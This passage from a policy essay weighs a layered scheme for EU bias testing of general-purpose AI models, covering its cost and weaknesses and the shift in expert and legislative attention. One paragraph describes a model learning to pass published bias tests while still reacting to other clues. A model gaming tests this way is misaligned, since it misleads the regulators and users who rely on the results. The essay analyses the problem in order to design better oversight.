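The tests would cover Colorado's seven fields, plus advice that people rely on for their health, money or legal rights. The AI Office could update the named list each year as new evidence came in.

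The core would cover the foreign-sounding names, and the named list would cover the accent, the homeless patient and the woman in the hostel. The provider in the hostel case could no longer overlook poverty, though it could still try to justify a small gap.

The open duty would be the most likely to help the bookkeeper, provided that "signs" is clearly defined. Signs could include published research, similar complaints from several customers, and the results of one extra test. The provider would run 10,000 realistic CVs through the model for 20 different jobs and examine any that the model rejected for every job, including jobs the applicant was well qualified for. If 150 of the rejected CVs had two columns, an engineer would probably notice, even if nobody had put page layout on a list.

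The layered version would leave out the expensive model, which the Code could address as an economic risk. It would also leave out the generated stories that portray one ethnic group as criminals, unless the drafters extended the tests beyond decisions and advice. Extending them might be worth doing, but it would require separate protection for lawful expression.

### Weaknesses of the layered version

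Its biggest weakness is that the Code can't change the AI Act, so providers could still argue that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and that they have no duty to run any of these tests. Only an amendment to the Act would remove that doubt.

The tests would also take a lot of work. If the named list had eight characteristics, there would be 14 including the six in the core, and testing each of them in seven fields and the EU's 24 official languages would take 2,352 tests. At 500 pairs per test, the model would have to give about 2.4 million answers. A company that can train such a model can afford the computing, but someone would also have to write convincing job applications for working-class speakers of Maltese and Slovene. The AI Office would probably have to accept a sample of languages, and some groups would wait years to be tested.

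Ranking characteristics has its own drawback. Providers would assign their best people to the core characteristics, because failing a test on those could delay a release. Poverty would officially rank below them, which is better than being forgotten but may not satisfy the people who have campaigned against the word "illegal". Moving poverty into the core would solve this but provoke a fiercer dispute about who gave the drafters the authority to do so.

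Published tests are also easy to train for. A model could learn to ignore the hostel addresses in the official test and still react to a charity's phone number or a gap in someone's employment. The AI Office could keep some of the tests secret and change the clues regularly, but then providers would be less certain about what they had to pass.

The open duty is the easiest to evade, because a provider rarely sees whom its customers hire and will find few signs of harm if it doesn't look for them. The extra test would help with errors in a single model, but not with a prejudice spread across several providers' models.

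### Expert attention has moved elsewhere

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to an official summary of expert opinion on general-purpose AI. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had a separate section on bias. It classed bias as a malfunction, along with unreliability and loss of control, rather than as a systemic risk, a category that included labour markets, privacy and market concentration. The second edition, in February 2026, dropped this section. It listed two malfunctions, unreliability and loss of control, and two systemic risks, effects on labour markets and on human autonomy.

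This is similar to what happened in the Code, where discrimination also lost its own place on the main list. But the change in the report is weak evidence that experts now consider bias less serious. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks, and an old problem like bias can drop out of such a report because it is already well documented.

The growth of the AIR taxonomy supports the same conclusion, with the same limitation. Naphade's software searched government documents from 2024 to 2026 and added 21 risks to the original 314. Most concerned topics such as stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks, faked election media and children's privacy. The software added a risk only if it matched no existing category, so it could have found many new rules against ethnic discrimination without adding to the total.

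Colorado's decision to narrow its AI law is a clearer sign, but of what lawmakers will accept rather than what experts believe. The legislature dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before any company had to comply with it, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as part of a national trend towards narrower state laws.
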